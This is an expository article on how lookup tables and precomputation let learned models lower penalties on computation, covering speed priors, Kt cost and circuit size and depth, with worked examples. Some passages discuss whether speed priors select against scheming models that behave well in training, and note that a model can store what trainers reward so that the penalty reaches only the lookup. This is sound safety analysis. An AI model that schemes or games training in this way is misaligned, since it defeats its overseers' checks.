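# How learned models use stored results to avoid penalties on computation

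## What a penalty on computation measures, and what it leaves out

A compute penalty is any term in a prior, a loss function or a reward that penalises a model for the computation it uses when it runs. A model here is anything a learning method can select to turn inputs into outputs, such as a short computer program, a circuit of logic gates or a neural network. People who propose such penalties usually want a model that does the intended job with less computation. A model can also reduce its computation by storing results in its memory or weights and looking them up. Both methods lower the penalty, and which one a given penalty favours depends on what it counts.

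### A table and a procedure

Suppose two programs each multiply two whole numbers from 1 to 10. One uses repeated addition, so it computes 7 × 8 by adding 8 to a running total seven times. The other stores all hundred products in a ten-by-ten grid and reads the answer from row 7, column 8.

Running time is the number of steps a program takes to answer one input, not counting the work of finding or training the program. If every pair is equally common, the adding program needs 5.5 additions on average. The grid needs one step if a read from memory counts as one step, though this understates the time for very large grids. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a program or model, including any tables it contains. The largest product, 100, fits into seven bits, so the hundred entries take 700 bits, and the instruction for reading them might bring the total to 750. The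 adding program is only a few instructions long, perhaps 300 bits.

That gap widens quickly. A grid for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries of 20 bits each and takes 20 million bits, while the adding program stays almost the same length. The small grid also can't give 11 × 12, because it has no row 11. The adding program returns 132 after eleven additions, even if nobody had that pair in mind when writing it. Computer scientists call the grid a lookup table, a stored list that gives the output for each input directly. If a learning method had found the adding program, the program would be a generalizing algorithm, meaning a learned procedure that gives right answers on inputs absent from training.

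A program can fill a table by precomputation or by caching. Precomputation means doing work before an input arrives and storing the results for later use. Caching means storing a result once the program has worked it out, so that it can look the result up next time. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the "rote learning" in Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s was what programmers now call memoization, which is caching applied to a function. Michie (1968), in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, proposed building memoization into programming languages. Every function would have a "rule part", the procedure, and a "rote part", the table, and the machine would use whichever was more convenient. Popplestone (1998), in a summary also titled *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, quotes a description of the mechanism, in which each evaluation by rule adds a fresh entry to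 the rote. The worked example was a factorial function with room for 100 stored values.

Most useful programs combine stored results with computation. Schoolchildren memorize the products of single digits and use them in long multiplication, which lets them work out 11 × 12. A program can also store part of its own control flow. For example, it might contain ten additions written out in a row instead of a loop. This avoids checking after each addition whether to repeat, but the program fails if a problem requires an eleventh.

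The physicist Charles Bennett gives a more extreme example. The second million digits of pi look random, and a "print program" that contains them verbatim can output them very fast, but it is about 3.3 million bits long. A tiny program can instead compute pi, discard the first million digits and print the next million, which takes far longer. Bennett notes in *Complexity in the Universe* (1994) that nobody has proved that no program for this string is both small and fast. More generally, a table may look like the only way to save time just because no one has found a better procedure.

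The printed digits add no information to the short program, which already determines them. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (Qiu, Wang and Xu, 2026) makes the same distinction for a database of logical facts. Going through the facts in a fixed order and deleting each one that follows from the rest leaves the core. A stored fact outside the core is a shortcut in the paper's sense. It adds nothing to what the database implies, but it saves a derivation. Storing it "pays description length to reduce future derivation cost", just as storing the multiplication grid does.

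### How a penalty enters, and why anyone wants one

A prior is a probability distribution over candidate models that the learner fixes before seeing any data. A common choice halves a program's probability for every extra bit of length, so a program of *L* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. The learner multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the probability that the candidate assigned to the data, and favours the candidates with the highest product. A regularizer does a similar job inside a training method. It is an extra term in the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

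total loss = error on the training data + α × penalty

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The most familiar regularizer penalizes large weights in a neural network, regardless of how much computation the network does, but a penalty can also be a count of steps. In reinforcement learning, training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss, so the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward.

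A prior over models works much like a regularizer. If we multiply a model's prior weight by the probability of the data under that model and take the negative logarithm, we get a sum of two terms, one for how badly the model fits the data and one for how improbable the model was beforehand. A prior that halves a model's weight for every extra step of computation therefore acts like a regularizer that adds one bit per step. The match is exact when the learner picks the single best model. A learner that averages over all models behaves somewhat differently, because many mediocre models can together outweigh a good one.

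A penalty that counts both bits and steps must set how many bits each step counts for. Suppose the score is *L* + *cT*, where *L* is the description length in bits, *T* is the average number of steps and *c* is the number of bits per step. Both multiplication programs answer all hundred questions correctly, so they have the same error. The table is 450 bits longer but takes 4.5 fewer steps, so it has the lower score when *c* is above 100. For the numbers up to 1,000, the table has the lower score only when *c* is above about 40,000.

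How often a question comes up matters as well, and Qiu and colleagues derive a break-even rule for caching that weights each stored result by its frequency. The arithmetic is easy to see in the running example. Storing only the answer to 7 × 8 takes about 15 bits, seven for the product and eight for the pair, and saves six steps whenever the pair comes up. If half of all questions are 7 × 8, the average saving is three steps and the entry pays at 5 bits a step. If the pair comes up once in a hundred questions, the entry pays only at 250 bits a step. (Both figures ignore the small cost of checking whether an answer is in store.)

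Whether memory or computation is the scarcer resource also depends on the machine. Evan Hubinger's essay *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that the human brain has a huge amount of local memory and very slow serial computation, so storing things is easier for it than working through long chains of steps.

The simplest reason to penalize computation is money, since a developer pays once to train a model and again each time it answers a query. A more theoretical reason comes from the study of prediction. Ray Solomonoff's prior gives each string of symbols the probability that a universal computer, fed random bits as its program, prints something beginning with that string. It favours short programs, regardless of how long they run. It is also incomputable, and *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) attributes this to random programs that may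 never halt, since no general method can identify them all. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which gives less weight to strings that take longer to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike describe it in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) as a computable alternative to Solomonoff's.

In AI safety, the appeal of such a penalty is that it might eliminate reasoning that nobody asked for. *Musings on the Speed Prior* quotes a report on how to get a model to say what it has worked out about the world, instead of what a human observer would conclude. The report was somewhat optimistic about penalizing computation time, because simulating all of a human's inferences for each question seems like much more work than looking up the answer the model already has, which is the behaviour people want in this case. Others hope that a similar penalty would select against scheming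 models, which behave well in training in order to pursue goals their trainers do not want.

### Steps, gates, depth and thinking

"Computation" can refer to several quantities, and a model can be frugal with one while spending freely on another.

For a program, the natural quantity to penalize is the number of steps it executes. A designer can penalize the average over some set of inputs or the maximum over all of them. The adding program averages 5.5 steps and never takes more than ten. Speeding up the easy products would lower the average but not the maximum. A step count also doesn't include the length of the program, so a table can grow without limit without increasing the penalty, unless the designer separately penalizes description length.

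A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, each of which combines a few bits into one, so it has no steps in that sense. It accepts only inputs of one length. Circuit size is the number of gates. Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how many operations must happen one after another. For example, a circuit that checks whether eight bits are all 1 needs seven gates if each gate checks two bits at a time. If the gates form a chain, with each one using the output of the one before, the depth is seven. If they form a tree, with four gates operating in parallel, then two, then one, the depth is three and the size is still seven.

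Penalties on circuit size and circuit depth treat stored results differently. A table inside a circuit is made of gates and wires, so a penalty on size counts storage as well as computation. Hubinger's essay acknowledges that the number of gates is itself "a type of description length" but still classes circuit size as a kind of speed prior. One commenter called that usage nonstandard, with some justification. A penalty on depth ignores the circuit's width, so it allows a much larger table.

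A neural network resembles a circuit in that its designers fix its depth in advance. A forward pass is one run through the network's layers from input to output, and it normally takes about as much computation for an easy question as for a hard one. Within those layers, training may find a shortcut, a learned solution that reaches the answer in fewer serial steps than the process it imitates. Suppose the task is to say whether a lamp is on after someone has flipped its switch a number of times. Imitating the process takes one update per flip, while combining the flips in pairs, as in the tree of gates, handles eight flips in three rounds. Such a shortcut is still a computation and need not contain stored answers.

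Language models can perform more serial steps by writing more text. They produce text in small pieces called tokens, with one forward pass for each, and many write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A designer can penalize these thinking steps, typically by subtracting from the reward for every token of reasoning. The penalty counts tokens but doesn't measure what is stored in the weights. If a model has memorized that 7 × 8 is 56, it can answer with no thinking steps, and the same is true of any longer calculation whose result is stored in the weights.

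### Work in training and work at run time

All of these penalties count the computation a model does when it runs and leave out the computation used to train it.

Filling the multiplication grid by repeated addition takes 550 additions. Each later question takes one step instead of an average of 5.5, so if the filling is counted, the grid saves computation overall from the 123rd question onward. Someone who fills the grid row by row can reuse each entry to get the next, since 3 × 7 is 2 × 7 plus one more 7. Filling it then takes only 100 additions, and the grid saves computation from the 23rd question onward. A penalty on running time counts only the steps taken after the grid is full, so under that penalty the grid does better from the first question, no matter how many additions it took to fill.

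Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe the same division of labour in machine learning. Training can search at length for a model whose responses already suit the task, or it can produce a model that does its own searching when it receives a question. They expect a penalty on running time to favour models that apply rules of thumb worked out during training. They argue for this hypothesis but don't test it with an experiment, and they name chess and Go as cases where precomputation had not scaled. Both games have so many positions that the best programs of the time searched through possible moves during play.

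A penalty on description length can have the opposite effect, favoring computation over stored results. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long, complicated maze. A model could store every turn of the correct path, which is fast to follow but takes many bits to write down, or it could use a general method for solving mazes, which is slower but shorter to describe. Under this penalty, the general method can score better even when the training data contain only that maze.

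A model can also store results after training has ended. A network that carries information from one moment to the next can compute a result once and look it up later, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that this kind of memory loosens the limit on how much a model can compute before it must answer. In this case the penalty does count the original computation, but only once. If the memory lasts for a thousand questions, that computation adds little to the average number of steps per question.

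A designer therefore cannot tell from a lower running time on the training questions whether the model has found a more efficient computation or has moved the old one somewhere the penalty does not reach. A question like 11 × 12 can expose a bare table, but such questions help much less when the stored item is a single conclusion that applies to new questions as well as old ones. *Musings on the Speed Prior* raises this problem for the hope that penalizing computation will discourage scheming. A model that has once worked out what its trainers reward can store that conclusion, and the penalty then applies only to the lookup.

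## Priors that penalize running time

How strongly a penalty on running time favors storage depends on how it weighs steps against bits. If each step adds a fixed penalty, a large lookup table can easily be the best choice. The classic formulas instead penalize the logarithm of the time, and under them a table is almost never worth the extra bits.

### Kt cost

The oldest of these formulas comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a reissue of a paper from 1984, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

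Kt cost = |p| + log t(p,x)

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits, x is the string it prints, and t(p,x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. With logarithms to base 2, the sum |p| + log t(p,x) is 310 for a 300-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, and 311 if it runs for 2,048. The Kt complexity of a string is the smallest such sum for any program that prints it. Complexity theorists still use the measure. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines it alongside a related measure that counts only program length but limits running time.

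The logarithm comes from a search method. Suppose we want a program that prints x but don't know which one does. We can run all programs side by side and give each a share of the time that halves with every bit of its length. A program of |p| bits then gets a fraction 2^(−|p|) of the time, so it finishes after about 2^|p| × t steps in total, and the logarithm of that number is the Kt cost. Levin showed that trying candidates in order of Kt solves any search problem as fast as possible, to within a constant factor. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives this factor as 2 to the power of the length of the best program, which is about 10⁹⁰ for a 300-bit program.

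Kt counts each bit of a program as a doubling of total time, because a blind search takes about twice as long to find a program that is one bit longer. It therefore includes an estimate of the work of finding the program, which plain running time leaves out.

Taking the logarithm of running time also makes the choice of machine matter less. If every program takes eight times as long on a slower machine, every Kt value rises by three bits and the ranking stays the same. Simulating one machine on another can slow a program by a factor of about log t, which *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) treats as inessential. For a million-step program, that factor is about 20, which adds a little over four bits.

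### Two speed priors

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) turned this search into a probability distribution. He had already set out the construction in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, starting from the postulate that the total probability of all strings that nobody can compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t.

The construction uses an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST takes every program of at most i bits and runs it for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, a 9-bit program gets two and a 10-bit program gets one. A program manages to print x in phase i exactly when its Kt cost is at most i. Schmidhuber's prior gives phase i a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, and within the phase it gives each program that prints x a weight of 2^(−|p|):

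S_Fast(x) = Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ × Σ 2^(−|p|), where the inner sum runs over the programs that print x in phase i

Filan and colleagues rewrote this sum so that the price of a bit is visible. A program first prints x in the phase whose number is its Kt cost, rounded up. Its contribution there is about 2^(−|p| − log t) × 2^(−|p|), which equals 2^(−2|p|)/t. It prints x again in every later phase, but each of those contributions is half the one before, so together they only double the total. Up to a constant factor, then,

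S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p,x)

where the sum runs over all programs that print x. Length counts twice. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that counts it once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p,x)

In this variant each program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its Kt cost.

Schmidhuber's GUESS, a randomized procedure that samples from his prior, shows why each extra program bit is penalized twice. GUESS tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, it sets a time budget of 2ⁱ steps. It then starts the machine. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, GUESS tosses the coin to supply the bit and halves the budget. Each extra bit has only a one-half chance of being right and also halves the remaining time, so the chance of completing the program falls by a factor of four.

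### Prediction, and the cost of computing the priors

S_Kt satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate in the form of an upper bound. Strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t, so those that need more than a million steps have a total probability of at most one millionth. This holds because every program p for such a string has a weight below 2^(−|p|)/t, and the terms 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1.

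Both priors also give slow programs less of the weight as data accumulate. Suppose one program prints the first n symbols of an endless sequence in n² steps, for every n. Programs that take n³ steps or more to print the same symbols have a share of the prior's weight that goes to zero as n grows, and the same holds for any two rates where one outgrows the other. However, n can have to be very large before this share becomes small. Under S_Kt, the slow programs together weigh at most 1/n³, while the fast one weighs 2^(−|p|)/n², where |p| is its length in bits. If the fast program is 200 bits long, the bound guarantees nothing until n passes 2²⁰⁰.

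The result on prediction is more useful. A predictor sees the symbols one at a time and guesses the next one, with a loss between 0 and 1 for each guess. Let μ be the true distribution of the data, and suppose that a program can compute μ in polynomial time, at least up to a constant factor. If L(S_Kt) and L(μ) are the total expected losses over n symbols of a predictor that uses S_Kt and of one that knows μ, then Filan and colleagues prove that

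L(S_Kt) − L(μ) ≤ 2Dₙ + 2√(L(μ) × Dₙ), with Dₙ = O(log n)

Dₙ measures how far the prior's probabilities fall short of the true ones. It grows only like log n because the prior penalizes a program that takes nᶜ steps by just c log n bits. When the sequence contains no randomness and correct guesses incur no loss, L(μ) is zero and the number of errors grows at most in proportion to log n. For Schmidhuber's prior, the proof covers only sequences without randomness. That prior penalizes length twice, which adds a term as large as the randomness in the data. This term can grow as fast as n itself, and the proof leaves the random case open.

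Neither prior is practical to compute. Approximating S_Fast for a string takes time exponential in the string's length by the method given, and approximating S_Kt takes doubly exponential time. No polynomial-time approximation can exist for either. If one did, a program could quickly print a sequence in which every symbol is the opposite of the prior's prediction. The predictor would then be wrong on every symbol of an easily computed sequence, which contradicts the logarithmic bound on errors. For a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time, approximating S_Fast takes only polynomial time, and approximating S_Kt takes exponential time.

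The gap between the two priors comes from long programs that do little beyond being read, such as a program that contains its output verbatim and copies it out. The machines in these proofs must read a whole program before they finish printing x, so a program of k + 1 bits takes at least k + 1 steps. Under S_Kt, all the programs longer than k bits could together hold as much as 1/(k + 1) of the weight, so an approximation cannot safely ignore them. Under S_Fast, everything left after k phases adds up to at most 2⁻ᵏ. These are bounds on combined weight, and any single table of stored output weighs far less than all possible tables together.

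### What a stored bit has to save

Take a program that needs T steps, and a second program that is k bits longer because it stores some results and needs only T′ steps. Under S_Kt the first has weight 2^(−|p|)/T and the second has weight 2^(−|p|−k)/T′. The second weighs more only if

T / T′ > 2ᵏ

Under Schmidhuber's prior the extra length counts twice, so the condition becomes T/T′ > 4ᵏ. For S_Kt, *Frontier Search* (Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues) states that a program m bits shorter can take 2ᵐ times as long at equal Kt. Ten stored bits must make a program about a thousand times faster under S_Kt, and about a million times faster under Schmidhuber's prior.

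Under S_Kt, storage can save at most log T bits for a program that runs for T steps, because no table can cut the time below one step. A program that runs for a year at a billion steps a second takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps, and the logarithm of that is just under 55. Even if storage reduced the year to a single step, it would raise the program's prior probability only if it took 54 bits or fewer, which is room for seven entries of the ten-by-ten multiplication grid. Under Schmidhuber's prior the limit is 27 bits. Bennett's program that prints the second million digits of pi from a stored copy would outrank a program that computes them only if that program's number of steps had about a million digits.

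In one kind of problem, search, storing part of the answer neither raises nor lowers the penalty under S_Kt. Suppose a program finds a 40-bit key by trying all 2⁴⁰ possibilities. If it stores the first ten bits of the key, it has 2³⁰ possibilities left to try, so it is ten bits longer and 2¹⁰ times faster, and its Kt value is unchanged. Achille and Soatto prove a general version for solvers that search for an answer they can check: the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up from past data equals the information that the data share with the solution. The theorem covers guided search and can't be used to work out how much time a table would save in an ordinary calculation. Repeated addition isn't a blind search, and storing a k-bit product speeds it up by a factor far smaller than 2ᵏ.

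*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post about whether such priors would select against scheming, discusses whether they favour a model that stores a useful fact or one that works it out again each time. The post favours storing, on the intuition that finding a fact by search means considering several wrong candidates as well. Suppose the fact takes k bits, the program already contains a search procedure that could find it, each candidate takes c steps to test, and everything else the program does takes R steps. Storing the fact cuts the time from about c × 2ᵏ + R to R but adds k bits to the program, so it lowers Kt cost only if it cuts the time by a factor of more than 2ᵏ. That happens only when testing a single candidate takes about as long as the rest of the program's work, or longer. If the program has no other use for the search procedure, the procedure's length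 counts too, and storing a short fact may then make the program both shorter and faster.

### A fixed price per step

The score for the multiplication programs charged a fixed price for each step instead. With λ for that price in bits, it is

cost = |p| + λt

With a fixed penalty of λ bits per step, storing k extra bits lowers the total penalty whenever it saves more than k/λ steps, regardless of how many steps remain. Under Kt, the penalty for each additional step shrinks as the running time grows. Going from T steps to T + 1 adds about 1.44/T bits, so one more step adds about a seventh of a bit to a ten-step program and about a millionth of a bit to a million-step program.

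The sizes in this example are invented but realistic. A system has 1,000 possible states, and a 200-bit rule gives the next state for each. Each question gives a starting state, and the answer is the state after a million applications of the rule. The example compares three programs for answering such questions.

The first simulates: it applies the rule a million times. It takes 200 bits and 10⁶ steps.

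A second program composes the rule with itself at run time. It first applies the rule once to each of the thousand states and stores the results in a list. It then looks up each result in that list to find the state two steps ahead, and does the same with each new list to get four steps ahead, then eight, and so on. After 19 doublings it has a list for every power of two up to 524,288. A million is the sum of seven of these powers, so seven more lookups give the state after a million steps. The first list takes 1,000 applications of the rule and the doublings take 19,000 lookups, or about 20,000 operations in all. The extra instructions bring the program's length to about 300 bits.

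The last program stores the final answer for each of the 1,000 starting states. The stored answers use 10,000 bits, at ten bits per state, and producing an answer takes a few steps, say four.

| Program | Bits | Steps | Kt cost | Cost at λ = 0.00001 | Cost at λ = 0.01 | Cost at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200 | 1,000,000 | 220 | 210 | 10,200 | 1,000,200 |
| Composition | 300 | 20,000 | 314 | 300 | 500 | 20,300 |
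| Stored table | 10,000 | 4 | 10,002 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,004 |

Under the linear penalty, simulation scores best when λ is below about 0.0001, because composition needs 100 more bits to save 980,000 steps. Composition scores best from there up to about 0.5. Across this wide range, the penalty does what its designers hope for, selecting a better algorithm that still works from the rule. Above about 0.5 the table scores best, so the penalty selects stored answers. Under Kt cost, simulation scores best, because composition's 50-fold speedup saves less than six bits, while its program is 100 bits longer.

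These thresholds depend on how storage adds to running time. If the machine has to read its whole program for each question, as the machines in the speed-prior proofs do, the table takes at least 10,000 steps and its threshold rises from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

The ranking of programs also depends on how many questions the penalty covers. If a program answers Q questions, the designer can count its length once and its running time Q times. The penalty is then |p| + λQt, which is the same as multiplying λ by Q. At λ = 0.000001, simulation has the lowest penalty for a single question, composition for ten thousand and the table for a million. Under the Kt penalty, Q questions add log Q to every program's total, so the ranking never changes.

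Multiplying by Q assumes that the program starts afresh on each question. If its working memory lasts from one question to the next, composition can build the complete table of answers in about 26,000 steps during the first question and then look up every later answer. From the second question on, it is as fast as the stored table, and it is still only a few hundred bits long. The prior then favors the stored table only if λ is above about 0.4, no matter how large Q is. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* concludes that such memory may leave no effective speed prior.

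Sun and colleagues think it reasonable, for programs that will run often, to prefer faster ones even if they are somewhat longer. Kt cost can't represent that preference, so they suggest replacing |p| with a root of |p|. In the illustrative example, a square root gives costs of about 34 for simulation, 32 for composition and 102 for the table, so composition has the lowest cost. With a fourth root, the costs are 24, 18 and 12, and the table has the lowest.

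### How strong a speed bias produces a table

Hubinger claims in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that if you push a speed bias far enough, "you just get a lookup table that memorizes everything". A commenter on *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* says much the same about a pure speed prior, and the respondent concedes that the extreme version is degenerate.

For a fixed, finite set of questions, a large enough charge per step, λ, favors a lookup table over calculation, provided that the lookup is faster. The table's length is finite, so at some value of λ the steps it saves outweigh its bits. The same is true of a logarithmic charge if the designer is free to strengthen it. If the cost is |p| + α log t, then α = 1 gives Kt cost and α = ½ matches Schmidhuber's prior. In the 1,000-state example, composition overtakes simulation when α reaches about 18, and the table overtakes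 composition at about 790. Both thresholds are far above the values of α in the two published speed priors.

Looking up an answer is not always faster than computing it. For example, a program can tell whether a number is odd by checking its last digit, and a table of answers would be no faster. An ordinary Turing machine can hold a table in its internal states and finish a lookup as soon as it has read the input, which makes it very hard for any other method to be faster. In a circuit, however, selecting an entry from a larger table takes more layers of gates, so the depth grows with the size of the table.

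Hubinger points out that a prior based only on Turing-machine running time cannot sum to 1. Infinitely many programs can differ only in instructions that never execute, and they all run equally fast, so each would have to get the same weight. The prior must therefore also penalize program length, which requires choosing how heavily to penalize length relative to time.

Neither of Hubinger's two examples is close to a complete table. One is the unrolled loop, like the ten additions written out in a row. Suppose the body of a loop takes 30 bits and three steps, the check for whether to repeat takes 20 bits and one step, and the training questions always need ten repetitions. The loop is 50 bits long and takes 40 steps. The unrolled version is 300 bits long and takes 30 steps, so the prior favors it only if the penalty is above 25 bits per step. Under Kt cost, the shorter running time saves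 less than half a bit. Unrolling can remove only the checks, so even when a check takes as long as the body, unrolling halves the running time and saves one bit.

The other example is a physics model. Perfect spheres bounce around in a cube, and during training most of them collide only with their close neighbours. A model trained with a strong preference for short programs should learn a general rule for collisions between any two spheres. A strong preference for speed instead favours checking only neighbouring pairs, which gives wrong predictions once the spheres mix.

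With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs to check at each moment. If each sphere has six fixed neighbours, there are only 300, so the checking is 16.5 times faster. Under Kt, that speedup saves about four bits, and a rule specifying which pairs to check will almost certainly take more than that. A fixed penalty per step favours the restriction much more. Over a thousand moments the restriction saves 4.65 million checks, which outweighs the length of a 100-bit rule once λ is above about 0.00002. A very mild penalty is therefore enough to select the brittle program, which would be harder to spot than a table because it still computes positions and collisions.

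Programmers have a better solution, which is to divide the cube into cells and check each sphere only against those currently in the same cell or adjoining ones. This method remains correct when the spheres mix, but it takes more bits and more steps than a fixed list of neighbours. If the spheres never mix in the training data, the extra bits and steps don't improve the learner's predictions on that data.

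Hubinger's reply to his own objection depends on this point. If the training data include plenty of mixing, the fixed list makes errors in training, and training eliminates it. He also doubts that a reasonable combination of speed and simplicity would generalize so badly, since a model that handles only local collisions can still handle them at positions it has never seen.

Varied data discourages storing final answers much more than storing intermediate results. In the 1,000-state example, suppose the questions also vary the number of applications, from one to a million. A table of every answer now takes 10¹⁰ bits and beats composition only if the prior penalizes each step as much as about half a million bits, up from 0.5 before. A program can instead store the 20 lists for the powers of two, which take 200,000 bits and answer any question in at most 20 lookups. This program beats composition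 if each step is penalized as much as about 10 bits, which is about 20 times the original threshold.

Stored knowledge isn't always a defect. The reply in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* gives the example of Go, where a player with limited time does much better using good rules of thumb than reasoning abstractly about the game, even though such rules are a step towards a lookup table.

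### Why a finite table fails on an endless sequence

A table with m entries has no entry for symbol m + 1, so a learner that predicts an endless sequence from tables must keep replacing them with longer ones.

Kt cost adds a program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time. As a sequence grows, a procedure that computes it soon has a lower Kt cost than a table that stores it. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives a bound of about n + log n for a program that stores a string of n bits verbatim and copies it out. A 300-bit procedure that prints the first n bits in n² steps has a Kt cost of 300 + 2 log n. The table has the lower cost up to about 308 bits. At 1,000 bits, the table's cost is about 1,010 and the procedure's is about 320. Each time the length doubles, the procedure's cost rises by only two bits, while the table's rises by about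 one bit for every added symbol.

A linear penalty on total time offers no such guarantee. Suppose a procedure takes 50 steps per symbol and the penalty λ is 0.1 bits per step. The procedure then adds five bits per symbol, while a table that copies a stored symbol in one step adds 1.1, one bit for storage and 0.1 for the step. The table has the lower total at every length. After each new symbol, the learner replaces its table with one that is one entry longer. A table ending in 0 has the same total as one ending in 1, so the learner never has a basis for predicting the next symbol. Filan and colleagues give a general reason to expect this. Their guarantee requires the prior's discount on the true distribution to grow more slowly than exponentially with the length of the data. An exponential discount is too large because a distribution that treats all strings of n bits as equally likely, and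 so predicts nothing, assigns the data a probability at most 2ⁿ times smaller than any other distribution does. A fixed penalty per step fails the requirement because it discounts the procedure by a factor that grows exponentially with n.

A designer can avoid the problem by penalizing the average number of steps per symbol instead of the total. The procedure's penalty then stays at five bits as the sequence gets longer, while the table still has to grow.

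A finite table can still help with a task that has no limit on input length if the table is part of a procedure, as the table of single-digit products is in long multiplication. It then speeds up the work by some factor at every length. If the table made long multiplication twice as fast, the speedup would save one bit under Kt cost, but storing the table would take about 700 bits.

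## Penalties on circuit size and depth

A lookup table inside a circuit is made of gates, so it adds to a penalty on circuit size. It adds little to a penalty on depth, because most of those gates can work in parallel. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* extends the size penalty to neural networks by counting the gates and wires needed to rewrite a network as a Boolean circuit.

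### How many gates a table takes

A Boolean function of n bits gives one output bit for each of 2ⁿ possible inputs, so its table has 2ⁿ entries, or 1,048,576 for 20 bits. A crude circuit uses a separate group of gates to recognize each input whose output is 1. This takes up to n × 2ⁿ⁺¹ gates, or about 42 million for 20 bits. The course notes *Lecture 2* reduce this to about ten million by splitting the table in half on one input bit at a time.

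Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n gates, and Oleg Lupanov later proved that no function needs many more. For 20 bits, that is about 52,000 gates.

Shannon's proof counts circuits, and *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity* (Beame, 2008) goes through the count. A description of a circuit lists each gate's type and the two places its inputs come from. Renumbering the gates doesn't change what the circuit computes, so many of these descriptions are duplicates. After accounting for the duplicates, circuits of S AND, OR and NOT gates compute at most (12eS)^(S+1) different functions, where e is about 2.718. With 20 input bits and 50,000 gates, this bound is about 2^1,032,000. There are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits, so circuits of that size compute fewer than one in 2^16,000 of them.

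Lupanov's half is a construction, which *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions* (Frandsen and Miltersen, 2005) works out in detail. For 20 input bits, the table can be arranged as a grid with 128 rows and 8,192 columns, then cut into 15 horizontal bands of at most nine rows each. Within a band, each column is a pattern of at most nine bits. There are at most 512 such patterns, so many columns must share one. The circuit builds each pattern once and uses one gate to connect each column to its pattern, so a single gate covers up to nine entries. Taller bands would let each gate cover more entries, but every extra row doubles the number of patterns to build, and the best band height is a little below n.

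Their formula gives about 163,000 gates for this circuit, three times the 52,000 from 2ⁿ/n. For small inputs, 2ⁿ/n is a rough estimate because the terms it omits shrink slowly as n grows.

Each gate in such a circuit stands for about n bits of the table. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) describes the same result in terms of compression: a circuit with 2ⁿ/n gates takes about as many bits to write down as the table itself. Circuit size therefore has a built-in exchange rate between storage and computation. Hubinger counts this as an advantage over penalties on running time, where the designer has to choose the rate, but he admits he has no particular reason to think the built-in rate is the right one for safety.

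A circuit that stores a table needs far fewer gates if it may make mistakes. Suppose it must be right on only 55% of inputs. Its correlation γ with the function, which is the share of inputs it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, is then 0.1. For 20-bit inputs, storing a tenth of the answers and guessing the rest takes about 6,300 gates. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) describes a smaller construction by Andreev, Clementi and Rolim, which uses about γ²2ⁿ/log(γ²2ⁿ) + n gates for n-bit inputs, or roughly 800 here, ignoring constant factors. A learner that weighs errors against circuit size could therefore settle on a poor approximation of a table when the full table would take too many gates.

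### Regular functions, and circuits without loops

"Almost every function" refers mostly to tables of answers with no pattern, and multiplication is an exception. Two numbers up to 1,000 fit into 20 bits, and long multiplication in binary takes about 550 gates: 100 to multiply the individual digits and at most 450 to add up the results. A circuit that stored all the products without using any pattern in them would need about 52,000 gates for each of the product's 20 bits, or about a million in total. A penalty on circuit size therefore strongly favors long multiplication over storing the products.

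By contrast, a table needs a smaller circuit than simulation does for the system with 1,000 states, where each question asks for the state after a million applications of a rule. A circuit can't loop, so simulating the system takes separate gates for each application, and at least a million gates in total. The table has ten input bits and ten output bits, and *Lecture 2* gives a generous upper bound of about 102,000 gates for a table of that size. The table's circuit is therefore smaller by a factor of about ten or more, although simulation had the lower Kt cost.

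Composition, the method that repeatedly doubled a list of results, also works differently in a circuit. Its lists are the same for every question, so the circuit doesn't have to compute them; its designer can compute them beforehand and build them in.

If the number of applications also varies between questions, up to a million, the input grows to 30 bits and a patternless table would take about 360 million gates. Storing only the 20 lists for the powers of two takes at most about two million gates. The smallest of these designs then combines storage and computation, as it did under a moderate penalty per step.

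### Why depth favors tables

The splitting method in *Lecture 2* also makes a table's circuit shallow. The first input bit selects one half of the table, the second bit selects half of what remains, and so on. A table with N entries takes log N selections, each a couple of gates deep, so doubling the table adds only one selection.

A slightly shallower design checks all the entries at once. For 20 bits, it takes one layer to invert input bits, five layers to combine 20 bits into a test for each entry, and 20 layers to merge up to a million tests into one answer, so no function of 20 bits needs a depth of more than 26. Few need much less, because a circuit of two-input gates with depth d has at most 2ᵈ − 1 gates contributing to its output. A function that needs 50,000 gates therefore needs a depth of at least 16.

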